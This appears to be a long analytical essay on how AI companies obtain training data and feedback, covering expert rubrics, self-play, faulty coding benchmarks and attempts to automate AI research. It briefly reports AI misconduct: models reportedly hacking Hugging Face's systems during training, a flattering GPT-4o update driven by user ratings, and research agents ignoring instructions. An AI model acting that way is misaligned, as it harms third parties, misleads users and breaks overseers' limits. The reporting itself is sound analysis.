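Peter McIntyre, the chief executive of Trajectory Labs, told Transformer something similar. His company builds environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the model reads. Building them requires people skilled at attacking AI systems. He said there are only so many of the best ones to hire, and that expanding too quickly would produce "slop".

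Both companies sell expert work, so they benefit if customers believe it is scarce. One founder in Barber and Denain's interviews disagreed, saying that experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage, and that their work is hard to check. Mechanize's job advertisement *Junior Software Engineer* invites applications from people who are about to graduate or have up to two years' experience, and requires no background in AI. Talented beginners may be able to write good programming tasks, especially with help from AI agents, but we can't infer from this whether they could write good ones for surgery or tax law.

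According to 硅星人Pro, some Chinese AI companies now test whether the data they buy improves their models, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was poor.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that each skill requires at least hundreds of experts and cites job advertisements for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files. The advertisements show that companies are buying very specific data, but not how much worse a model would do without it.

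The size of the market is better evidence that experts still matter. AI companies would have little reason to pay billions of dollars for this work if their own models could do it as well. The spending doesn't show how long experts will continue to matter. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, predicts that more capable models will increase the demand for expertise, but he is Mercor's chief executive and was announcing a $750 million investment in the company. Models already do a good deal of the work around the experts. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, though those salaries presumably exclude its contractors' pay.

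### Rubrics for work that no program can test

A program can't run a legal argument or a medical consultation to see whether it works, so experts in these fields write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should and shouldn't contain. A language model then compares each answer with the rubric.

HealthBench, a medical benchmark that Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, works this way. In it, 262 physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 conversations about health and gave each criterion a number of points, which could be negative for harmful advice. The score is:

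score = points for criteria met ÷ highest possible points

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 8 points for recommending emergency care, 5 for asking about other symptoms and 4 for using plain language, and subtracts 6 for suggesting an unsafe medicine. An answer that recommends emergency care in plain language but also suggests the medicine gets 8 + 4 − 6 = 6 of 17 possible points, a score of about 0.35. The physicians have already decided how serious each mistake is, so the model that applies the rubric only has to check whether the answer meets each criterion.

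Arora and colleagues compared the grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians who judged the same answers against the same criteria. In five of the seven areas they examined, the grader agreed with physicians more closely than the average physician did.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) gave graders a less structured task. Professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks from their own work, and other experts chose the better of two finished pieces of work. An automated grader agreed with a human expert 66% of the time, while two human experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

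The automated graders therefore came close to the experts, but partly because the experts often disagreed with one another. In GDPval, two experts chose differently in 29% of comparisons, which limits how precisely a model could learn from either one.

Both studies also measured the grader's agreement with experts only on answers from models that had not been trained on its scores. A model trained on those scores will produce more of the answers that the grader overrates. The original agreement figure would then no longer apply, so a company would need experts to keep checking the grader during training.

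### Attempts to do without experts

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had one language model set and solve its own programming puzzles. The model proposes a short program and an input. A computer runs the program to check that it works and to obtain the correct output. The model then has to predict the output, work out an input that would produce it, or reconstruct the program from examples.

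A second reward encourages the model to set useful puzzles:

reward for setting a puzzle = 1 − share of attempts that solve it

The reward for a puzzle is zero if the model solves it in every attempt or in none, and 0.75 if the model solves it in two of eight attempts. This automates the adjustments to task difficulty that builders make by hand.

Zhao and colleagues used no puzzles or solutions written by people, apart from one trivial program to start the process. Average scores across tests of programming and mathematics rose by about 6 percentage points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10 for one with 7 billion and 13 for one with 14 billion. The smallest model soon stopped improving, while the larger ones were still getting better after 200 training steps.

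Before this training, the models had learned from a huge amount of human-written code and mathematics, and the researchers had chosen the three kinds of puzzle. The same method improved a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by only about 3 points. A model's gains from this training seem to depend heavily on what it learned earlier.

Absolute Zero could check its answers by running programs, but *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had no such check. One copy of a model wrote mathematics questions, another answered each question several times, and the system treated the most common answer as correct. A model with 4 billion parameters improved by about 6.5 points on mathematics tests. However, the questions became harder with each round, and by the third round the share of the most common answers that were actually correct had fallen from 79% to 63%.

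Wei, Sun and colleagues applied self-play to larger software projects in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025). A model introduced faults into working programs, wrote tests that exposed the faults, and learned to fix them. It improved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that engineers have checked. Nobody had to write bug reports or tests for this training, but people had written the original programs, which gave the model examples of working code to return to.

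Language models can also generate whole environments, including imitation websites, their tasks and the graders. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many imitation websites have too many faults to be useful. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* warns that a model's score on generated tasks can diverge sharply from its score on unfamiliar tasks that people selected. Such a model has become better at the generated version of the work, and a company needs an independent test to detect this.

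### When passing the tests isn't enough

Django's developers both read and test proposed changes before accepting or rejecting them. To examine how much the reading matters, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written changes (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026).

The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest acceptance rate a model could be expected to reach, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the reviewers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions,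 while others broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their changes after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

Reed uses this result to argue that a model's SWE-bench score can rise without any increase in the share of its work that maintainers accept, but METR's figures don't support so strong a claim. The share that maintainers accepted also rose from older to newer models, though apparently about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. When METR looked only at models that were the best available at release, the difference was too uncertain to show that the two rates really differed.

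### When the tests reject correct work

A test can also be too strict. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138.

In one task, the hidden tests required a function called get_annotation, but the description never mentioned that name. A programmer could fix the fault perfectly and still fail by choosing another name. In another task, the developers' original repair had fixed three faults, but the description mentioned only one. Models often fixed that one and failed because of the other two.

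Training on such a task would discourage correct fixes that don't use the required name. Suppose that four of eight attempts fix the fault, but only one of those four happens to choose that name. Under the method described at the beginning, that attempt has an advantage of +2.65. The other three correct attempts have an advantage of −0.38, the same as the four that didn't fix anything, so training makes all seven less likely.

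OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 needed only a short hint about the Django login problem to reproduce the fix, including the exact condition the developers had added. A high score could therefore come partly from memorized answers.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a harder collection, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks then reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation because about 30% of the tasks turned out to be faulty. If both figures are right, the leading model passed faulty tasks that make up at least 10% of all the tasks. Some tests accepted incomplete work.

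In this audit, AI agents supervised by a researcher were useful but missed some problems that human engineers noticed. The agents identified 200 faulty tasks and the engineers identified 249. The engineers were more than twice as likely as the agents to say that a task's main fault was tests that checked too little. Where the agents had named a type of fault, the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs 74% of the time.

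Problems written by experts can be just as unreliable. Mathematicians wrote and checked the questions in FrontierMath, yet Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that a later review found errors in 42% of them. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Before the corrections, Epoch's notice *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

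### The human-quality ceiling

In Forethought's analysis of data bottlenecks, Davidson describes another limit on data from experts. AI companies have improved their training data by finding the best human work, paying experts to demonstrate their skills, and asking models to recreate complex software that people have already built. He calls the quality of the best such data the "human-quality ceiling". Companies can reach this ceiling by extracting knowledge that already exists in people's minds or products, but to go beyond it they have to construct better data themselves.

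A model might train its successor by working on a problem for a long time, then teaching the successor to reach the same answer more quickly. It could also design tasks that require better software than anybody has written. Davidson expects this to be harder than learning from people, but he doesn't expect progress to stop, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer are easier than solving it. He thinks human experts can already write tasks that teach models to do better than people.

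He also argues that progress would still accelerate, because the extra difficulty would be about the same at each stage. Suppose three successive improvements would otherwise have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress still accelerates. But if checking gets harder at each stage, so that the improvements take 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long, each takes 18 months and progress no longer accelerates. Davidson's conclusion depends on how the difficulty of checking changes as AI systems improve.

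Some problems are clearly easier to check than to solve. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is quick, but finding those two factors from 8,051 alone takes much longer. Similarly, checking a formal proof with software is easier than finding the proof, and timing a program is easier than making it faster. A system can practise such tasks far beyond human ability because the check remains reliable.

Rubrics and software tests are less reliable, and their mistakes matter more when success is rare. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of good answers and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones:

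| Share of attempts that are good | Share of accepted answers that are good |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8% |

In the last row, the grader is right 90% of the time, yet more than nine in ten of the answers it rewards are bad. If a second grader must also accept each answer, and its mistakes are independent of the first's, the share of accepted answers that are good rises from 8% to 45%. The share hardly rises if the two graders make the same mistakes, as copies of one model might.

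A company can reduce this problem by choosing tasks that its model already solves fairly often. It can also use better models as graders. The audits of FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro support Davidson here, since AI found many errors that the benchmarks' creators had missed, but the audits relied on people to confirm them. If a model's work becomes too advanced for experts to judge, nobody can measure how well its grader agrees with the experts.

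Reed objects that automated researchers can't judge success at a task they don't yet understand. The objection applies less to AI research, where a company can train a new model and see how well it performs, than to fields where the company has no access to results.

Even in software, some results take a long time to appear. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* notes that existing tests don't measure whether code will be easy to maintain. A design can pass every test when it's finished and still make the next year's changes slow and expensive. AI agents could simulate that year in a few hours by making hundreds of changes to the program, but they would first have to guess which changes its users would want.

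## AI research inside the data centre

An AI company can get real feedback on AI research inside its own data centre, because the models it trains and tests there are real. The experiments run on computers and often finish within hours. The company has the experts on site, and it can record everything that they and their AI agents try. Few fields outside games and mathematics offer such good conditions for AI systems to improve through practice.

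Failed experiments usually waste only computing time. In one exception, OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked the systems of the company Hugging Face, as Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

### Engineering, experiments and direction

Favaro and Clark's *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, divides the work of building a model into engineering and research. Engineers write the code and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Designing an experiment and choosing a direction are both research, but they differ in how soon anyone can tell whether they went well.

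Suppose a team wants its models to use less memory. An engineer who rewrites the code can measure the saving within minutes and run tests to see whether the program still gives the same outputs. To find out whether the change makes the model less capable, researchers can train two small models, one with the change and one without, and compare how well they predict text held back from training. A computer calculates the two models' scores automatically, perhaps overnight.

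No program scores the design of the experiment. Somebody has to decide whether the two models are large enough, whether the held-back text resembles what users write, and how many repetitions are needed to rule out luck.

The team waits longest to learn whether it chose the right direction. It may have to train and release its next large model before it knows whether saving memory was worth the effort, and it will never see what it would have achieved by working on something else.

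### Successes with a clear score

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, works on problems whose solutions can be scored quickly. People give it a working program and a second program that scores any new version. Language models suggest changes, a computer runs and scores each result, and the best versions are included in the models' next prompts. A bad suggestion does little harm because the scoring program rejects it.

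Novikov and colleagues, who developed AlphaEvolve, used it on Google's systems. They used it to improve the rule that assigns jobs to machines, since a machine can run out of memory while its processors sit idle. AlphaEvolve tested candidate rules in a simulator based on records of past jobs. In real use, the rule it found recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity, which confirmed the simulator's results. AlphaEvolve also made one calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster. This shortened total training time by only 1%, because the calculation was a small part of it.

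Earlier agents, built on models from 2024, gained less from extra time than people did. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues) compared agents with 61 human experts on seven research-engineering problems. When both had two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agents.

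Anthropic has since given each new Claude model the same test. Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model, and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 sped it up by an average of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that nobody should expect the same gain in training real models. The test is more useful for comparing each Claude model with earlier ones and with people.

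In April 2026, Anthropic also reported on a group of agents that worked as automated alignment researchers. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, a small-scale version of the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another.

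The score compared each result with a floor, the weak model's own performance, and a ceiling, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers:

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a result of 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of it in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring method, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

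### Two unpublished papers, six days

All these tasks came with a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research without one, using what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central research question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked that paper's authors to review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent could not have found the answer online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

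Other researchers have sent AI-written papers to ordinary peer review, but its verdicts depend heavily on chance. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and report only those accepted.

The shadow evaluations used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. In the first, the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators investigated whether a language model's personality could be broken into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's internal numbers. The second, led by Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto, concerned TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The task was to design a way to detect when new data made such a model less accurate, before anyone knew the correct answers.

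In each main run, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for graphics processors, and full use of a computer and the web. It could also send drafts to several AI reviewers. People intervened to fix a software bug, extend the original deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personality paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper scored 1. David Africa, an author of the personality study, called the agent's choice of experiments "bizarre". Nguyen objected that the other agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

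The agents did well at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The researchers behind the original papers also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

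Kirgis and colleagues studied the agents' logs to find out what went wrong after that:

- **Judgement.** The agents rejected promising ideas after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.
- **Response to criticism.** The AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing better experiments.
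- **Backtracking.** Neither agent abandoned its overall approach and started again. The TabPFN agent had dropped six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that the task was impossible.
- **Use of resources.** Both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline.
- **Instructions.** Both papers exceeded the page limit, and the agents ignored rules about how long to explore.

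The TabPFN agent proposed an alarm that would work with any model. It scored 0.76 on artificially altered data but only 0.60 on data that had changed naturally (0.5 is no better than guessing). Even in AI research, an experiment can have a sim-to-real gap if the researcher chooses convenient data.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, in case the original software had limited Claude's performance. This agent found a dataset with natural changes, an improvement. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left for larger experiments. It repeated nearly all the other failures.

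Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers they were judging, and may have preferred their own approaches. They had also spent much longer on the original research than the agents had, but the agents left some of their credit unspent, so more time probably would not have helped them much. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had restricted the model's abilities in AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released better models.

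The team also disclosed its likely biases. Narayanan is a member, and several core researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The team recruited co-authors with other views, published the expert reviews, and released the detailed logs for the paper that has since become public. The co-authors still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or became locked into early conclusions.

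### Could an AI reviewer provide the missing score?

The agent's own AI reviewer never recommended accepting either paper in about fifteen rounds of revision. If such a reviewer can reliably recognise good research, a company could use its verdicts for reinforcement learning, and agents might learn the judgement they lacked. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so they can't tell whether the reviewer recognised quality or would have rejected anything. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

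Anthropic has tested a smaller part of research judgement, choosing the next step. Its staff collected 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

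These moments favoured Claude because the researcher had made a mistake in each one. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview's suggestions would win about 42% of the time. The models are improving at this task, but the result doesn't show that they generally choose better than researchers.

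Anthropic argues that AI research could speed up greatly even if Claude never develops good judgement about what to study. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well.

Kapoor and Narayanan disagree in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They accept that agents will speed up work with a clear score, such as making existing systems more efficient, but they don't expect this to cause explosive progress in all areas. They also acknowledge that open-ended research may not be essential to self-improvement. The disagreement is therefore about how much of AI progress depends on questions like the two the agents failed to answer.

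### How AI companies measure their own automation

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined internal records, including staff messages, and rated the work on a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

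By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work. None of the work reached AL5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. On this scale, leading a task doesn't include deciding that the task is worth doing.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

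Companies also measure how much their staff produce. In spring 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day to the company's systems as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the figure still implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

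Staff surveys give similarly large numbers. In March 2026, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams estimated their output with Mythos Preview at a median of about four times what they would have produced without AI. By October, informal polls put the gain from the best internal model at about 12 times.

People are poor judges of how much AI tools speed up their work. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed that the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) criticised the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its small sample and for the breadth and framing of its questions.

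### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. For the report, a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They measured how quickly the company's models were improving on a combined index of benchmarks.

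Since October 2025, the models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In one year, Anthropic had made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at its earlier pace. Anthropic itself had found no sustained doubling of its pace in September. The technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models.

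METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that share applies here, then without AI's help Anthropic's models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times. People still did the research, mostly with AI as an assistant. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

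The result depends on the method. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. The index also consists mostly of tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI warns that the faster progress in its own measures may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to check.

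Outsiders can't examine much of the evidence because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence was ambiguous.

| What somebody measured | Who measured it, and how | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research that Claude leads | Anthropic, using its models to rate internal records | 26% in August 2026 |
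| Research tasks of a few days | OpenAI, by its own measurements | "Research intern" goal reached in September 2026 |
| Code per engineer | Anthropic, by counting lines | 8 times the 2024 level in spring 2026 |
| Output per person | Anthropic's staff, by estimating their own | 4 times in March 2026, about 12 times in October |
| Pace of model improvement | METR, from Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 times the earlier pace |

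Personal output could rise much faster than overall progress even if the staff's estimates were right. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that was sped up, and s is how many times faster that part now is. If AI does 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.046), or about 2. Making AI infinitely fast at the same 55% would raise this to only 2.2. If AI could do 90% of the work 12 times as fast, research would go 5.7 times as fast.

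These shares are illustrative, because nobody has published the real ones. The remaining work could include choosing research directions, checking code and waiting for large training runs. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck.

Before these figures appeared, *When AI Builds AI* found that public evidence on the subject depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes a wider set of measures, including how researchers divide their time, how much of the research budget is spent on capital, and how often AI systems subvert human oversight.

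### When small experiments mislead

Large training runs are too expensive for testing every idea, so researchers usually try ideas on small models first. These models are real, but they are only stand-ins for the large one the company wants to build. Some methods help small models but not large ones, and others are useful only at a large scale.

In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google adapted the transformer to recognise images. It was a few percentage points less accurate than conventional networks of similar size when trained on about 1.3 million images, but matched or beat the best of them when trained on 300 million. Conventional networks have a built-in assumption that neighbouring parts of an image are related. This helps when data is scarce, but the transformer could learn such patterns from enough examples. A researcher who had tested it only on the smaller dataset might have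 abandoned it.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. A model's error often falls steadily as the computing used in training grows. Suppose that C is the amount of computing, and that two methods follow these formulas:

error of old method = 4 × C^(−0.05)

error of new method = 5 × C^(−0.07)

| Computing used | Error of old method | Error of new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
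| 1,000 | 2.83 | 3.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1.90 |

The new method looks worse in both of the smaller experiments, but at the largest scale the old method would need almost three times as much computing to match it. An agent rewarded on experiments of size 1,000 would learn to reject the new method.

Careful researchers would train models of several sizes and notice that the gap was closing. They could then extend the two curves to predict the crossing point, which is at about 70,000 for these formulas. AI companies make such predictions before large training runs. But a prediction far outside the measured range can fail, as the simple transistor formula did at 3 volts, and an ability that matters to users may not improve as smoothly as an average error.

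Anthropic's automated alignment researchers ran into this problem when their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Finding the failure required a test at close to full size. Such tests would become a bottleneck in a software intelligence explosion, because the number of ideas would grow while the stock of chips, by definition, stayed fixed. Agents that produced ten times as many ideas would have to test each one with a tenth of the computing power, or leave most of them untested.

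More efficient training would relieve part of the computing shortage. If an improvement halved the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, the company could run twice as many experiments at that level. But its largest models would improve too, so researchers would still have to predict a big model's behaviour from much smaller ones.

### The paradigm tax

Today's models know a lot about AI research because their training data includes many papers on the transformer, programs that use it, and forum posts about why training runs failed. If automated researchers replaced the transformer with something very different, the next models would start with almost no such material about the new design. Davidson calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax".

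The tax could discourage a company from switching to a better technique. Suppose a new design makes training 20% more efficient, but the company's agents are half as productive with it for the first few months. At first, the company might lose more from slower research than it gains from the design. The tax would matter less for a change that made training ten times as efficient.

Agents could quickly produce a research literature on a new technique. Mint reported that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. If they all began using a new technique, they could soon record more experiments with it than people have published on some older methods. Those records would include failures, which researchers often leave out of papers. But copies of the same model may overlook the same problems, whereas rival groups of people have different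 habits and reasons to correct one another.

Human researchers also had little to read about the transformer when it was new in 2017, and they learned to use it by experimenting. Automated researchers could do the same if they are good at research and not only at applying what they have read. The shadow evaluations raise some doubt about this. Nguyen's team asked for an alarm that exploited the unusual features of models like TabPFN, which most existing methods were not designed for. The agent gave up on those features and proposed an alarm that would work with any model. This might be a paradigm tax, but the personality study failed too, so unfamiliarity with the technique may not have been the cause.

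### What users still supply

A company can measure in-house how well its model predicts text, but it needs feedback from people outside to learn what they want the model to do and which of its behaviours annoy or harm them.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. The company later said that its automated test results had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update first had seemed to like it. A few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no test for flattery. Users soon noticed the problem, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within three days of its release.

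OpenAI learned from users' complaints that it needed to measure flattery. It could then write a test and run it on every later model without waiting for more complaints. An automated researcher might have thought of that test in advance, but it would have had to pick flattery out of all the ways a model might go wrong.

Feedback from real users can be an imperfect measure of what is good for them. OpenAI said that the update had used a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have contributed to the problem, since people sometimes approve of flattery.

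Anthropic's staff supply much of the feedback for AI research by giving Claude real tasks and correcting its mistakes. Feedback from the public still matters, even for the company's engineering. To test how well Claude reviews code, Anthropic went back to faults that had disrupted its public service and found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. Anthropic could run this test without users only because past users had already exposed the bugs.

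For other fields, the company still has to get "last-mile" data from outside. Kapoor and Narayanan list data from real-world experiments among the bottlenecks that might slow AI progress. They add that some bottlenecks, such as the past shortage of good training environments, are hard to see until they start to block progress.

METR found no evidence of a serious bottleneck in data, algorithms or computing that would stop Anthropic's progress over the following 12 months. Infobae reports that METR changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and had little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic had paying customers throughout the period METR studied, so its record can't show how fast a company would improve its models if it stopped learning from users.

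## Would skill learned in simulation carry over, and how long would the rest take?

Suppose an AI company fully automated its own research. Its systems would have practised writing code and running experiments, but not nursing, practising law or running a shop. In his Forethought essay, Davidson argues that they could still learn most other work quickly:

1. A trained network copes badly with new kinds of task, but the method that trained it usually works on them too.
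2. Automated researchers could therefore use digital tasks to develop a method that learns from as little data as a person does, and it would also work on real jobs.
3. The company would then need only a modest amount of real data about each job, which it could collect in months.

Like Cotra, Davidson expects simulation to reduce the amount of real data needed, but he doesn't claim that it can replace real data. His argument also begins after a company has automated AI research, and he accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay that automation.

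### Does a learning method carry over?

AlphaZero's chess network can't play Go, but the same method trained networks for both games. Engineers developed the transformer for text and later used it for images, sound and robot control. Davidson also cites human learning, which evolved among hunters on the savannah and now lets people learn string theory.

Human learning evolved in the real world, so this example shows transfer from one part of the world to another, not from a simulation to the world. There is also a selection effect, because the methods everyone remembers are the ones that spread. AlphaZero's search needs exact rules, so it can't be applied directly to a shop.

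A method can also work in a new field without being efficient there. The transformer needed far more training images than conventional networks did, because it lacked their built-in assumption about images. If automated researchers developed a method that needed very little data on digital tasks, it might owe some of its efficiency to assumptions that only suit those tasks.

Davidson proposes testing for transfer. Researchers could develop a method on coding and mathematics, then try it on World of Warcraft, accounting software and outdated government computer systems. Unlike evolution, they would deliberately keep only the methods that transferred well, and they would check those on a few real jobs.

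These tests would rule out many narrow methods. But nearly all digital tasks let a learner start again after a mistake, and most record exactly what happened. A method that depends on these conditions could pass every digital test and fail in a hospital. The plan therefore needs the few real jobs, though they could also be its slowest part.

### What transfer experiments have tested

In 2025, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind directly tested whether a machine-made learning method transfers. Their Nature paper, *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, describes how a computer can find the rule that adjusts a learner after each attempt, a rule that people normally design. A neural network acted as the rule. Many agents used it to learn video games, and a training program changed the rule so that agents using it would score higher. The researchers then stopped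 changing the rule and gave it to new, untrained agents.

A learning rule developed on 57 Atari games did better on those games than the best rules people had designed. It also did very well on sets of games that weren't used to develop it. This supports Davidson's claim that learning methods transfer.

The choice of practice problems mattered too. When Oh and colleagues developed a rule on 57 simple grid puzzles instead, it did much worse on Atari. Adding more varied games to the original set produced a rule that worked better on unfamiliar tasks. Even with the best rules, the agents needed far more practice than a person would, and nobody tried the rules outside a computer.

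Other researchers have tested whether a trained network can transfer its skill to new tasks, and Davidson expects this kind of transfer to work less well. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Guertler and colleagues had a small language model play a three-card version of poker against itself. They reported gains of 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning tests, although the training contained no mathematics questions. *Play to Generalize* (Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model that can process images got better at illustrated mathematics problems after practising games such as Snake.

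These gains may come from skills the models already had rather than new ones. Both experiments used Alibaba's Qwen models. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues raised another Qwen model's mathematics score by about 20 percentage points with rewards given at random. The training seems to have drawn out abilities the model had already learned from human writing, and training on poker might do the same.

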